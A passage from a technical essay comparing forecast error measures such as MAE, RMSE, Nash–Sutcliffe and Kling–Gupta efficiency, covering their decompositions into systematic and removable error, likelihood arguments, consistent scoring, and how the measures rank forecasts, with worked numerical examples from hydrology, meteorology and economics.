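| 1,000 | 0.98 to 1.04 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

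(The published results for sets of four contain a slip. Two of the MAEs are 1.16 or more but only one RMSE is, which is impossible because the MAE never exceeds the RMSE.)

With 100 or more errors, the RMSE is within 5% of the true standard deviation. With only 4 or 10, neither the RMSE nor the mean absolute error is reliable, and Chai and Draxler sensibly suggest listing the errors themselves.

The simulation also counters the complaint about the square root of n. The upper limit of the RMSE rises to about 800 in the largest sets, but the RMSE itself stays at 1.00. Sample size matters more when a few errors are enormous, because a small sample will usually contain none of them and a larger one will contain some. That fits the observation in Eos that the RMSE often grows with the area or period studied.

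However, the last column weakens Chai and Draxler's case. The MAE settles down just as well, at 0.80, which is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. A reader who knows that the errors are normal and unbiased can multiply the MAE by 1.25 and get the same normal curve. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017), a conference abstract on ocean forecasts, gives this conversion and recommends the MAE for real-time work, where bad observations are likely. It adds that the MAE varies less from sample to sample. The raw MAE does, but after multiplication by 1.25 it varies more than the RMSE. The RMSE therefore has a small advantage for normal errors, since estimating the standard deviation equally well from the MAE takes about 14% more errors.

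Errors are not always normally distributed. Chai and Draxler mention an earlier comparison of modelled nitrogen dioxide with satellite measurements, in which the RMSE was between 1.63 and 2.29 times the MAE. For unbiased normal errors the ratio would be about 1.25, and a bias would lower it, so those errors must have included far more large ones than a normal distribution would produce.

Chai and Draxler also argue that squared error changes smoothly as a modeller adjusts a parameter, while absolute error has a kink that complicates the calculus. Forecasting centres therefore minimise sums of squares when they blend observations into a model's starting state. This is a good reason to fit models with squares, but a modeller who does so can still report the MAE. Chai and Draxler add that the RMSE usually separates models more clearly because it gives more weight to large errors. That is true,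 but in the four-forecast example one forecast produces all of the separation, and another sample might easily have reversed it.

### Is the RMSE a proper distance?

Willmott, Matsuura and Robeson (2009), in *Ambiguities inherent in sums-of-squares-based error statistics*, add a geometric objection to squared errors, which they credit to the statistician Paul Mielke. A distance should satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule behind the index of agreement that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. In their example, distances of 4 from a to c, 2 from a to b and 3 from b to c satisfy the rule because 4 is less than 2 + 3, but their squares violate it because 16 is more than 4 + 9.

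Chai and Draxler reply that this example counts against the MSE but not the RMSE. If we treat n forecasts as the coordinates of one point and n observations as those of another, the RMSE is the straight-line distance between the points divided by √n. Straight-line distances satisfy the triangle inequality in any number of dimensions, and they still satisfy it when they are all divided by the same number.

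For the six winter days, a third series that lies halfway between forecast and observation each day has an RMSE of 1.12 degrees from either one, and the two add up to the direct RMSE of 2.24. Its MSE from either one is 1.25, and those add up to only 2.5, half of the direct MSE of 5. Chai and Draxler are right that the RMSE is a proper distance, but this doesn't help much in choosing a measure, because the MAE is one too.

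### What the errors themselves suggest

Hodson (2022) argues in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* that statisticians had already resolved this 200-year-old debate. Neither measure is inherently better, because each follows from a different assumption about how the errors are distributed.

The reasoning uses likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observations that actually occurred. Suppose that the errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Multiplying the probability densities of all the errors and taking the logarithm gives

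log L = −n log σ − (n/2) log 2π − (1/2σ²) Σ (Pᵢ − Oᵢ)²

Only the last term depends on the forecasts, so for any σ the likelihood is highest for the model with the smallest sum of squared errors, and therefore the lowest MSE and RMSE.

Now suppose instead that the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the bell curve. With b for its width, the logarithm becomes

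log L = −n log 2b − (1/b) Σ |Pᵢ − Oᵢ|

and the model with the lowest MAE has the highest likelihood. Hodson suggests the RMSE as a first choice for variables that are roughly normal. For variables such as daily rainfall, with many small values and a few large ones, the first choice is the MAE.

The same formulas can be used to judge which assumption suits a given set of errors. The best-fitting σ is the RMSE and the best-fitting b is the MAE. Comparing the likelihoods at these values shows that the normal curve fits better if the RMSE is less than about 1.32 times the MAE, and the Laplace curve fits better if it is more. For the six winter forecasts the ratio is 1.12 and the likelihood is 2.7 times as high under the normal curve, which is weak evidence from so few errors. For the uneven model the ratio is 2 and the likelihood is 5 times as high under the Laplace curve. The Laplace curve also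 fits the nitrogen dioxide errors better, since their ratios are 1.63 and above, so Hodson's argument supports using the MAE for an example that Chai and Draxler chose themselves.

Real errors often fit neither curve. In models of rainfall and river flow, errors tend to grow with the flow and to persist from one day to the next. Taking logarithms of the flows can stop the errors from growing with the flow, but a dry river's flow of zero has no logarithm, and replacing the zero with a tiny positive number creates huge errors on the logarithmic scale. Hodson's most general remedy is to write down a likelihood that suits the problem, although its value, unlike an MAE in degrees, means nothing by itself.

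Hodson faults both sides. Chai and Draxler were wrong to suggest that the MAE suits only uniformly distributed errors, and their advice to discard extreme outliers is unsatisfactory. Willmott's side was right that the MAE is less sensitive to outliers than the RMSE, but measures based on medians are even less sensitive. R. A. Fisher showed in 1920 that squared errors are best when errors are normally distributed. Real observations usually include some outliers, however, and Fisher let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote to the paper saying that absolute errors often did better in practice.

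Hodson also says that reporting both measures can be "unnecessary and potentially confusing" when the evidence clearly favours one. This seems too strict, because a reader needs both numbers to compute their ratio, which is a quick test of the assumption behind Hodson's choice between them.

The likelihood argument has a more serious limit. It identifies the model that makes the observations most probable, which is usually what a scientist choosing between models wants to know, but a dam operator may care more about the damage the errors cause. If doubling an error quadruples the damage, it does so whether the errors follow a Laplace distribution or a normal one.

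### Which number should a forecaster issue?

A forecaster who is unsure about tomorrow has to reduce a range of possible outcomes to a single number, and the best number depends on whether it will be scored by mean absolute error or root-mean-square error. Advocates of both measures leave this out when they treat the forecasts as fixed.

Let Y be the uncertain outcome and c the number issued. As with a constant baseline, the expected squared error is smallest when c is the mean of Y, and the expected absolute error is smallest when c is its median. The median is best for absolute error because raising c slightly increases the error for every outcome below c and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above c. Raising c therefore lowers the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above c.

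In 1985 Allan Murphy and Harald Daan called a measure consistent if it matches the instruction given to the forecaster. In Gneiting's formal version, a measure S is consistent for a quantity t, such as the mean, if

E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

for every other forecast x and every distribution that Y might have. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median.

If the distribution is symmetric, mean and median coincide and the forecaster has no dilemma. Rainfall, river flow and pollution are rarely symmetric. A standard example is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome is normal. Let that logarithm have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The median outcome is then e⁰ = 1.00, and the mean is e^0.5 = 1.65, because a few very large outcomes pull it up. Two forecasters know this distribution perfectly. One always issues the median and the other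 always issues the mean:

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | MBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 1.00 | 1.13 | 2.26 | −0.65 |
| Mean, 1.65 | 1.26 | 2.16 | 0 |

The variance of this distribution is e(e − 1) = 4.67, so the RMSE of the mean forecast is √4.67 = 2.16. For the median forecast we add the squared bias, and √(4.67 + 0.42) = 2.26. The expected absolute error of any forecast c is

E|Y − c| = c[2Φ(ln c) − 1] + 1.65[1 − 2Φ(ln c − 1)]

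where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With c = 1 the first term vanishes and the second gives 1.65 × 0.683 = 1.13. With c = 1.65 each term is 0.63.

The two forecasters have the same information, but each scores better on one measure. The median forecast has the lower MAE, 1.13, and a bias of −0.65. The bias is not a mistake by the forecaster. Adding 0.65 to every forecast would remove it but raise the MAE to 1.26.

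Which forecast is more useful depends on its purpose. If the outcomes are daily inflows to a reservoir, the mean forecasts for 100 days add up to about 165 units of water, which is the total that arrives on average. The median forecasts add up to only 100, so an operator planning the season's storage needs the mean. Someone who wants a forecast that is equally likely to be too high or too low tomorrow needs the median, because the mean would be too high on 69% of days.

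Gneiting shows that comparing forecasts can be misleading when the error measure isn't named in advance. In a simulation of 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, a statistician who knew the process exactly forecast the true mean each day, while a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lower MSE, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had the lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97. The median minimizes the expected absolute error, and the distribution was so skewed that its median was less than half its mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge as the statistician, who was told to expect the MAE and so issued the median, had an MAE of 0.86.

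Gneiting therefore wants organisers either to disclose the measure beforehand or to ask for a specific quantity and score the forecasts with a measure consistent for it. This qualifies the usual advice to report several measures. When the outcomes are skewed, an organiser who scores one set of forecasts on both the MAE and the RMSE is asking for two different numbers, so Gneiting would let each competitor submit two forecasts. Reporting both measures is still harmless when the aim is to describe how a model has performed.

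### An old problem in new weather models

Machine-learning weather models have made the choice of error measure more important. Many learn by minimising squared error on past weather, so their forecasts approximate the mean of the possible outcomes. A conventional model computes one physically plausible course of the weather from one starting state and is not tuned to a particular error measure in the same way. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) attributes the muted extremes in machine-learning forecasts to this training target and does not treat them as a defect.

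The log-normal example shows how large the handicap could be. Suppose a third forecaster issued an outcome drawn at random from the correct distribution, as an ideal physical simulation might. The RMSE would be 3.06, against 2.16 for the mean forecast. The MAE would be 1.72, so the simulation would still be at a disadvantage under absolute error.

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, propose a way round this problem. They convert each model's single-number forecasts into probability forecasts with the same statistical method, then score the probabilities. In a test with 10,000 simulated outcomes, forecasts of the mean had a lower RMSE than forecasts of the median (7.58 against 7.75) but a higher MAE (5.09 against 5.00). The new score was 3.52 for both, as it should be for forecasts that contain the same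 information.

When they applied it to real forecasts, the machine-learning model GraphCast still beat the leading physical model, from ECMWF. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to extremes and again found that machine-learning models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative in most settings. Using the RMSE may have made these models look better than they were, but it does not fully explain their success.

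### Large errors and the meaning of "average"

The choice between the MAE and the RMSE depends mostly on how the cost of an error grows with its size. If the cost is proportional to the size of the error, the MAE is the right measure and the median is the right forecast. If the cost grows with the square of the error, the MSE (or its root) is the right measure and the mean is the right forecast. In the four-forecast example, at one euro per degree, the uneven model's errors cost 7 euros and the other model's cost 8. At one euro per squared degree, they cost 49 and 16 euros respectively.

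Many costs follow neither rule. If each unit of shortfall costs three times as much as each unit of excess, the best forecast is the 75th percentile of the outcome's distribution, which is 1.96 in the log-normal example. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) covers an intermediate case, the generalized Huber loss. The ordinary Huber loss squares small errors and counts larger ones in proportion to their size. If the switch comes at an error of 1, the best log-normal forecast is about 1.15, between the median and the mean.

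Some writers think the MAE deserves priority even when nobody has specified a loss function. Willmott and Matsuura call it the "more natural" measure, and Robeson and Willmott write that the MAE "is the average error". The economists Diebold and Shin (2016) reach a similar preference in *Assessing Point Forecast Accuracy by Stochastic Error Distance*. They draw a curve showing the share of errors at or below each value, which for perfect forecasts jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. They measure a model's inaccuracy by the area between its curve and the perfect one, and prove that this area equals the expected absolute error.

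In the uneven model, for example, three quarters of the errors are zero. If the error of 7 is positive, the model's curve stays at 0.75 from zero until it reaches 7. The gap of 0.25 over a length of 7 has an area of 1.75, which is the MAE. Getting the MSE instead requires weighting each part of the gap by twice its distance from zero. Diebold and Shin see no obvious general reason to do this beyond mathematical convenience.

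The result shows that absolute error needs no special weighting when error is measured by the plain area, but using the plain area is also a choice. Diebold and Shin discuss a related distance that squares the gap before adding it up. This distance is 0.44 for the uneven model and 2 for the steady model, a far larger difference than between their MAEs. A user who fears large errors also has a good reason to give them extra weight.

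Willmott's side is closer to ordinary usage, since most people who ask how far a forecast misses on average mean the sum of the misses divided by their number. For the uneven model that average is 1.75 degrees, but no forecast missed by that amount, because three were perfect and one was wrong by 7 degrees. The median miss is zero, which is right for most of the days but doesn't reflect the one large error, which matters most. No theorem determines which of these numbers is the "average error", so a modeller who uses the phrase should say which one it means.

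## How much systematic error can be corrected

Modellers split their error into systematic and unsystematic parts largely to find out how much of it they can remove. Robeson and Willmott give the usual interpretation, that respecifying a model with a large systematic error can normally reduce its consistent over- or under-prediction. For the six winter forecasts, Willmott's systematic part is 2.37 out of an MSE of 5. On this interpretation a good correction should remove nearly half of the error, but the best straight-line correction removes only 1.04.

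The gap arises because Willmott's split regresses forecasts on observations. The line gives the typical forecast for each observation, so a forecaster would have to know the observation to use the line as a correction. On days 1 and 3 the forecast was 0, but the systematic error was +0.77 degrees on day 1 and −1.20 on day 3, because the observations were −3 and 2. A rule based only on the forecast would make the same correction on both days, so it could not subtract 0.77 on one and add 1.20 on the other. A forecaster can remove the offset of −1 degree because it is the same every day. But the proportionality error in Willmott's split, which contributes 1.37 to the MSE, can be removed only after the observations are known.

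### Fitting the observations to the forecasts

A usable correction starts from the forecast, so the modeller has to fit the observations as a function of the forecasts:

Ôᵢ = Ō + k(Pᵢ − P̄), with slope k = r sₒ/sₚ

Here Ô is the average outcome that the line gives for a forecast of P. Each error again has two parts:

Pᵢ − Oᵢ = (Pᵢ − Ôᵢ) + (Ôᵢ − Oᵢ)

The first part equals MBE + (1 − k)(Pᵢ − P̄). The second is the scatter of the observations about the new line, which sums to zero, and still does after we multiply each term by its forecast. The cross term therefore vanishes, as it did in Willmott's split, and

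MSE = MBE² + (1 − k)² sₚ² + (1 − r²) sₒ²

A linear correction can remove the first two terms and nothing else. Multiplying the forecasts by any number except zero and adding a constant leaves r² unchanged, and the observations stay as they are, so the third term cannot move. The first two terms cannot fall below zero, and both reach zero when the forecaster issues Ô in place of P. (Multiplying by zero gives a constant forecast, which has an MSE of at least sₒ².)

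For the six pairs, k = 32.5/35.5 = 0.92, and the three terms are 1, 0.04 and 3.96. The corrected forecasts are 1.0, −2.6, 1.0, 2.0, 4.7 and 2.9 degrees. Their RMSE is 1.99 degrees, down from 2.24 for the original forecasts, and nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting the offset.

Economists were using this split more than a decade before Willmott proposed his. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) regressed outcomes on forecasts because forecasts are predictors by definition and come before the outcomes. They called the three terms the mean, slope and residual components, and described the correction as a shift of the line followed by a rotation. They credited Henri Theil with much of the approach, including the name "optimal linear correction".

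In 1988 the meteorologist Allan Murphy derived the equivalent split for skill scores. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, write it as

NSE = r² − (r − sₚ/sₒ)² − (MBE/sₒ)²

For the six pairs, this is 0.556 − 0.005 − 0.112 = 0.44. The square of the correlation, r², is therefore the NSE that the forecasts would have after the best linear correction, so it measures their potential skill.

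The removable part can be large. In one set of forecasts of US gross national product from 1953 to 1963 that Mincer and Zarnowitz examined, the slope component made up 55% of the MSE and the mean component 5%. With hindsight, a linear correction could have removed about 60% of the squared error. In two sets of industrial production forecasts, the residual component made up 95% of the MSE, which left almost nothing to correct.

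However, a correction tends to look more effective on the forecasts used to fit it than on new ones. Mincer and Zarnowitz point out that a sample will show some offset and some slope error even if the forecasts have neither in the long run. If the errors are independent and normal, with constant variance, perfectly calibrated forecasts will appear to have a removable share of 2/n on average, which is 18% for eleven years and 33% for six days. The six winter forecasts have a removable share of 21%, less than the 33% expected by chance. Mincer and Zarnowitz recommend testing whether the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Here the test gives a p-value of 0.63, so these data provide no evidence that the forecasts need correcting.

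A stricter check corrects each day's forecast with a line fitted to the other five days. This raises the MSE from 5 to 7.02, whereas the line fitted to all six days lowered it to 3.96. Even with a longer record, as Mincer and Zarnowitz say, a correction helps future forecasts only if the forecasting method and the process behind the outcomes stay much the same.

### When Willmott's share is too high or too low

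Willmott's unsystematic part is (1 − r²)sₚ², whereas the part that no linear correction can remove is (1 − r²)sₒ². Both splits add up to the same MSE, so

removable part − Willmott's systematic part = (1 − r²)(sₚ² − sₒ²)

The two agree when the forecasts vary exactly as much as the observations, or when all the points lie on a straight line. The timid forecaster's points lie almost exactly on a line, so the common reading works in that case.

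Willmott's systematic part is larger than the removable part when the forecasts vary less than the observations, as in the original six pairs, and smaller when they vary more, where it can be much smaller. In Legates and McCabe's test at Baton Rouge, the Thornthwaite estimates of evapotranspiration had a standard deviation of 64 mm, against 36 mm for the observations, and a correlation of 0.81. From these figures, Willmott's systematic part is about 15% of the MSE, but a linear correction could remove about 73% of the MSE and reduce the RMSE from 40 mm to about 21 mm.

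The rule of thumb for winds off Charleston, which Willmott and colleagues thought hardly worth refining, is a similar case. The systematic share of its error was only 11%, but the winds it predicted varied too much. The published standard deviations imply that one shift and one re-scaling would cut its RMSE from 7.63 metres per second to 5.9 or less. The best scaling factor is a little under one half, which roughly undoes the rule's doubling of the wind speed at the coast. The same correction would improve the statistical model less, from 5.45 to about 5.0, though that model would still be the better of the two.

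### A calibrated forecast can look half systematic

The common reading fails most clearly for a calibrated forecast, one that equals the average outcome on the occasions when the forecaster issues it. Here is a small example, in which a forecast of 1 precedes outcomes of 2 and 0, and a forecast of −1 precedes outcomes of 0 and −2:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, P | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
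| Observation, O | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Error, P − O | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Willmott's fitted value, P̂ = O/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Systematic error, P̂ − O | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unsystematic error, P − P̂ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Half of the MSE is systematic in Willmott's sense, but rescaling the forecasts cannot reduce the MSE. Multiplying every forecast by g changes the MSE to 1 + (1 − g)², which is lowest when g = 1. Doubling the forecasts would raise the slope of Willmott's line to one and reduce the systematic error, as he defines it, to zero, but it would also double the MSE.

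The general result follows from the definitions alone. A calibrated forecast has no offset, and the slope of O on P is one, so r sₒ/sₚ = 1 and sₚ = r sₒ. The slope of P on O is then

m = r sₚ/sₒ = r²

and Willmott's systematic part is (1 − r²)² sₒ². The whole MSE is (1 − r²) sₒ², because the two removable terms are zero. Dividing one by the other gives

Willmott's systematic share = 1 − r²

For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the systematic share of the error is 10% when r² is 0.9, 50% when it is 0.5, and 80% when it is 0.2. The removable share is zero in every case. As forecasts reach further ahead and r² falls, more of this forecaster's error will therefore appear systematic. At the extreme, if the forecast is the observed mean every day, all of the error counts as systematic.

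Models tuned to squared error come close to this situation. Gupta and colleagues show that, for a given correlation r, the NSE is highest when the forecasts' standard deviation is r times that of the observations. They plot five years of observed and simulated daily flow in the Austrian river Pitten, using a model tuned to the NSE. The slope of observed on simulated flow is 0.96, close to the ideal of one, but the slope of simulated on observed flow is 0.77. Leaving aside any offset, their correlation of 0.86 and ratio of standard deviations of 0.90 imply that about 20% of the MSE is systematic in Willmott's sense, but that re-scaling could remove less than 1% of the MSE.

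Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, use the removable part to compare forecasts tuned to different measures. They calculate the skill that forecasts would have after the best linear correction, against the best blend of climatology and persistence:

potential skill = 1 − √[(1 − r²)/(1 − γ²)]

where γ is the correlation between an observation and the one available when the forecaster issues the forecast. They applied this to a year of day-ahead solar power forecasts from 32,400 combinations of physical models. The forecasts with the lowest MSE had an actual skill of 36.13% and a potential skill of 36.42%, so they had almost nothing to gain from correction. Those with the lowest MAE had 33.65% and 36.07%, which means that a linear correction could remove most of their disadvantage in RMSE. Mayer and Yang caution that a badly biased forecast can also have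 a high potential skill, so the score does not describe the forecasts that users actually received.

### Why damped extremes can still be a fault

Willmott's split is well justified for models that have to reproduce the natural range of variation. An engineer who sizes a spillway from simulated floods will build it too small if those floods are too low, and this can happen even with a calibrated model. The slope of P on O measures this damping of the extremes. Gupta and colleagues accept regression in both directions because each answers a different question. Regressing observations on simulations is sensible for forecasts in ordinary conditions. For unusual events they prefer to regress simulations on observations, which addresses the question "If a flood occurs, can we forecast (simulate) it?"

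The two aims conflict, as different linear versions of the six winter forecasts show. All of them have the same correlation, 0.75, and the last four have no offset:

| Version | Standard deviation (observed: 2.99) | Slope of P on O | Willmott's systematic part | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As issued | 2.43 | 0.61 | 2.37 | 5.00 |
| Offset removed | 2.43 | 0.61 | 1.37 | 4.00 |
| Best linear correction | 2.23 | 0.56 | 1.76 | 3.96 |
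| Stretched to the observed spread | 2.99 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 4.53 |
| Stretched until the slope is one | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 7.12 |

Once the offset is removed, the best linear correction reduces the forecasts' variation a little further. This lowers the MSE but raises Willmott's systematic part from 1.37 to 1.76. Removing that part entirely requires stretching the forecasts until they vary a third more than the weather did. Stretching also increases the scatter, so the MSE rises to 7.12, compared with 5 for the original forecasts.

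Selecting days by their outcome also makes good forecasters look too cautious. In the four-case example, the forecast before the highest outcome, 2, was 1. The forecaster could not tell case 1 from case 2, and a forecast of 2 in both would have been right once and wrong by 2 once. Extreme outcomes are usually partly due to influences nobody could foresee, so even an ideal forecast of the mean will be less extreme than those outcomes on average.

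Robeson and Willmott could reply that respecifying a model means more than re-scaling its output. A hydrologist might add snowmelt to a model that lacked it, so that the simulated floods are larger in the right years and r increases. This could reduce both the damping and the MSE, so a large systematic part is a fair reason to look for a missing process. However, one cannot tell from the split whether a process is missing, because a calibrated forecast of something only half predictable has the same systematic share as a calibrated model that is missing half of the relevant physics.

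### What the Kling–Gupta efficiency favours

Gupta and colleagues were worried that tuning models to the NSE damps their floods. They began with another way of writing the MSE:

MSE = 2sₚsₒ(1 − r) + (sₚ − sₒ)² + MBE²

The terms measure errors in correlation, variability and mean. For the six pairs they are 3.69, 0.31 and 1. The variability term is not a removable error, since matching the spread of the observations after removing the offset raises the MSE from 4 to 4.53. Gupta and colleagues therefore gave the three faults a score of their own, the Kling–Gupta efficiency:

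KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (sₚ/sₒ − 1)² + (P̄/Ō − 1)²]

A perfect model scores 1. Unlike the NSE, the KGE gives a higher score to a model that varies as much as the observations, even when its correlation with them is below one.

Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Kling-Gupta linear regression*, worked out what this does to a linear model. Fitting it for the highest KGE gives the ordinary least-squares forecasts, stretched about their mean until their variance equals that of the observations. The mean and the correlation do not change. With r as the correlation of the least-squares fit, the two methods compare as follows on the data used for fitting:

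| | Least squares | Highest KGE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of forecasts | r sₒ | sₒ |
| MSE | (1 − r²) sₒ² | 2(1 − r) sₒ² |
| NSE | r² | 2r − 1 |
| KGE | 1 − √2(1 − r) | r |

These are the third and fourth versions in the table of winter forecasts, with MSEs of 3.96 and 4.53. Unless the correlation is perfect, no linear fit is best on both scores. Stretching lowers the NSE more when the correlation is weaker. With an r of 0.95, the NSE falls only from 0.9025 to 0.90. With an r of 0.4, it falls from 0.16 to −0.20, so forecasting the observed mean would have been more accurate.

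Tyralis and Papacharalampous checked this on ten French rivers, forecasting each day's flow from the flow on the previous day or two. They fitted the models to data from 1999 to 2008 and tested them on the following ten years. In the fitting period, the KGE models had the higher KGE and the least-squares models the higher NSE on every river, and this pattern largely held in the test period. They leave the user to choose between reducing variance and replicating it. This seems right, although the extra squared error is hard to justify for an ordinary forecast of tomorrow's flow. When the predictors contain no linear information, maximising the KGE produces large, useless swings instead of a constant forecast.

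The KGE also has a weakness that matters outside hydrology, because it uses the ratio of the means, which depends on where the scale has its zero. The six winter forecasts have a KGE of 0.26 in degrees Celsius, and most of the penalty comes from the ratio of the means, which are 0.5 and 1.5. In Fahrenheit the means are 32.9 and 34.7, and the KGE is 0.68. River flow has a natural zero, so changing its units does not affect the KGE.

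*Mean squared error, deconstructed* objects more broadly that composite scores are inherently subjective and cannot be interpreted even when their components can. The equal weights in the KGE are a choice, and Gupta and colleagues offer a version with adjustable weights. They also say that their main purpose was to expose the problems of squared error, not to present an improved measure. A modeller who shares that purpose will find the correlation and the two ratios more useful than the single score.

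### A split that treats both data sets alike

When neither data set is a trusted reference, both regressions are arbitrary. Duveiller and colleagues get a third split from the principal axis, which runs along the longest direction of the cloud of points. They treat perpendicular distances from this axis as unsystematic and the rest of the squared difference as systematic. For each point, (P − O)² is twice the squared perpendicular distance from the line P = O. The same factor of two applies to the unsystematic part, which is twice the mean squared perpendicular distance from the principal axis.

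For the six pairs, the variances are 8.92 and 5.92 and the covariance is 5.42. The variance at right angles to the principal axis is the smaller eigenvalue of the covariance matrix:

(8.92 + 5.92)/2 − √[((8.92 − 5.92)/2)² + 5.42²] = 1.80

Doubling it gives an unsystematic part of 3.59 and leaves a systematic part of 1.41. The three splits therefore give these results for the same forecasts:

| Split | Line | Systematic part | Share of MSE |
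|---|---|---|---|
| Willmott | Forecasts on observations | 2.37 | 47% |
| Symmetric | Principal axis | 1.41 | 28% |
| Mincer and Zarnowitz | Observations on forecasts | 1.04 | 21% |

Exchanging P and O swaps the first and last methods but leaves the symmetric one unchanged, so the symmetric method suits a comparison of two satellites. However, it does not measure how much error can be removed. In the four-case example of a calibrated forecast, 24% of the MSE counts as systematic under the symmetric split, but re-scaling can remove none of it.

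Duveiller and colleagues compared two global estimates of plant growth for June 2007. In the deciduous forests of the northern temperate zone, the systematic share was 68%, although the correlation between the estimates was −0.01. A regression could remove any difference between the means there, but with so little correlation it would give one map almost the same value throughout these forests.

### Faults that no straight line shows

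All of these splits describe the errors with a straight line, and many real faults don't follow one. Suppose a model is 2 degrees too warm in spring and 2 degrees too cold in autumn, and that the two seasons have the same observed temperatures:

| | Spring | Spring | Autumn | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Forecast | 10 | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| After the best linear correction | 10 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
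| After a correction for season | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |

Suppose forecasts are 2 degrees too high in spring and 2 degrees too low in autumn, so the MSE is 4, and Willmott's regression of forecasts on observations has a slope of one and no offset. His method then counts the whole error as unsystematic. Regressing observations on forecasts gives a slope of 0.5, which suggests halving each forecast's distance from the mean. This reduces the MSE to 2, but it is the wrong correction because it damps the forecasts and leaves the seasonal fault in place. Subtracting 2 degrees in spring and adding 2 in autumn would remove all the error. The "irreducible" third term is therefore irreducible only if the correction is a linear function of the forecast alone.

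Ruzzante and colleagues show that the overall Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is a weighted mean of the NSEs for separate components of the flow, such as the seasonal cycle and the differences between years. If the seasonal cycle supplies 90% of the variance, a model that scores 0.98 on it and 0.2 on everything else has an overall NSE of 0.90. A correction fitted to the whole record will also mostly fit the seasonal cycle, and may do little to reduce errors in the dry years that worry a water manager.

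Jawad, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric*, object that the usual efficiency scores measure the whole record against one long-term mean, as if the river's behaviour never changed. They replace that mean with a benchmark that varies over time. They report that conceptual and machine-learning models trained this way reproduced wet and dry years better, and especially the slow decline of flow after a peak. Training on the KGE had improved overall variability but still favoured high flows over low ones.

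A modeller can also split the MSE without using a regression line. *Mean squared error, deconstructed* splits the MSE of three streamflow models at 1,021 gauges across the United States into components such as season and variability, which a modeller can combine into "seasonal variability". The simplest version is to sort the errors by month, or by wet and dry spells, and compute the MBE of each group. If a group's bias persists in years that the modeller did not use to estimate it, subtracting it will probably reduce the error, whether Willmott's split counted it as systematic or unsystematic.

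## When the measures rank forecasts differently

Suppose two models are compared on RMSE, NSE, MAE, E1, dr and d, and one does better on the first five. These five results are not independent and give less support than they seem to, because some of the measures always rank models in the same order on a fixed set of observations.

The NSE equals 1 − MSE/sₒ², and sₒ² is the same for every model tested on the same observations, so the model with the lower MSE always has the higher NSE and the lower RMSE. Similarly, the model with the lower MAE always has the higher E1 and dr. The indices d and d1 need not match either ranking, because their denominators depend on the forecasts.

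| Measures | What varies from model to model | Ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| MSE, RMSE, NSE | Squared errors | Always the same within this row |
| MAE, E1, dr | Absolute errors | Always the same within this row |
| d | Squared errors and squared potential errors | Can differ from every other row |
| d1 | Absolute errors and potential errors | Can differ from every other row |

The five wins amount to two separate results, one on squared error and one on absolute error. The measures are only sure to agree this far if every model is scored on the same occasions. If one model crashed on ten stormy days and the modeller leaves those days out of its score alone, the variance of the observations, sₒ², also differs between the models. Tyralis and Papacharalampous point out that the NSE gives each river's squared error a different weight, so NSE and MSE can also rank the models differently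 when averaged over several rivers.

Squared and absolute error can rank forecasts differently, as they did for the two log-normal forecasters. Sorting each model's errors by size shows whether this might happen. If model A's smallest error is no larger than B's smallest, its next no larger than B's next, and so on up to the largest, then A does at least as well as B on the MAE, the RMSE and any other average penalty that grows with the size of the error. The steady and uneven models didn't meet this condition in either direction, since their sorted errors were 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, 0, 0, 7. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a higher d, however, since correcting the second winter forecast lowered d without increasing any error.

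### Constant forecasts

The starkest disagreement concerns forecasts that never change. Suppose one forecaster issues the observed mean, 1.5 degrees, on all six winter days, and another issues 4.5 degrees:

| | 1.5 every day | 4.5 every day |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 2.99 | 4.23 |
| NSE | 0 | −1.01 |
| MAE | 2.67 | 3.17 |
| E1 | 0 | −0.19 |
| dr | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| d | 0 | 0.47 |
| d1 | 0 | 0.44 |

The second forecaster is 3 degrees too warm on average and does worse on the first five measures, but much better on d and d1. Forecasting −1.5 every day, which is 3 degrees too cold on average, also gives a d of 0.47.

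Tyralis and Papacharalampous prove that this happens with any data. Among constant forecasts, d is lowest at the observed mean, where it is zero, and highest exactly one standard deviation above or below it. To see why, let the constant lie k standard deviations from the observed mean, and let m be the mean absolute deviation of the observations divided by their standard deviation. In units of sₒ², the average squared error is 1 + k². The average squared potential error is the mean of (k + |Oᵢ − Ō|/sₒ)², which comes to 1 + k² + 2km. So

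d = 1 − (1 + k²)/(1 + k² + 2km) = 2km/(1 + k² + 2km)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by k turns this into 2m/(k + 1/k + 2m). The sum k + 1/k has its minimum value of 2 at k = 1, so d is largest there and equals m/(1 + m).

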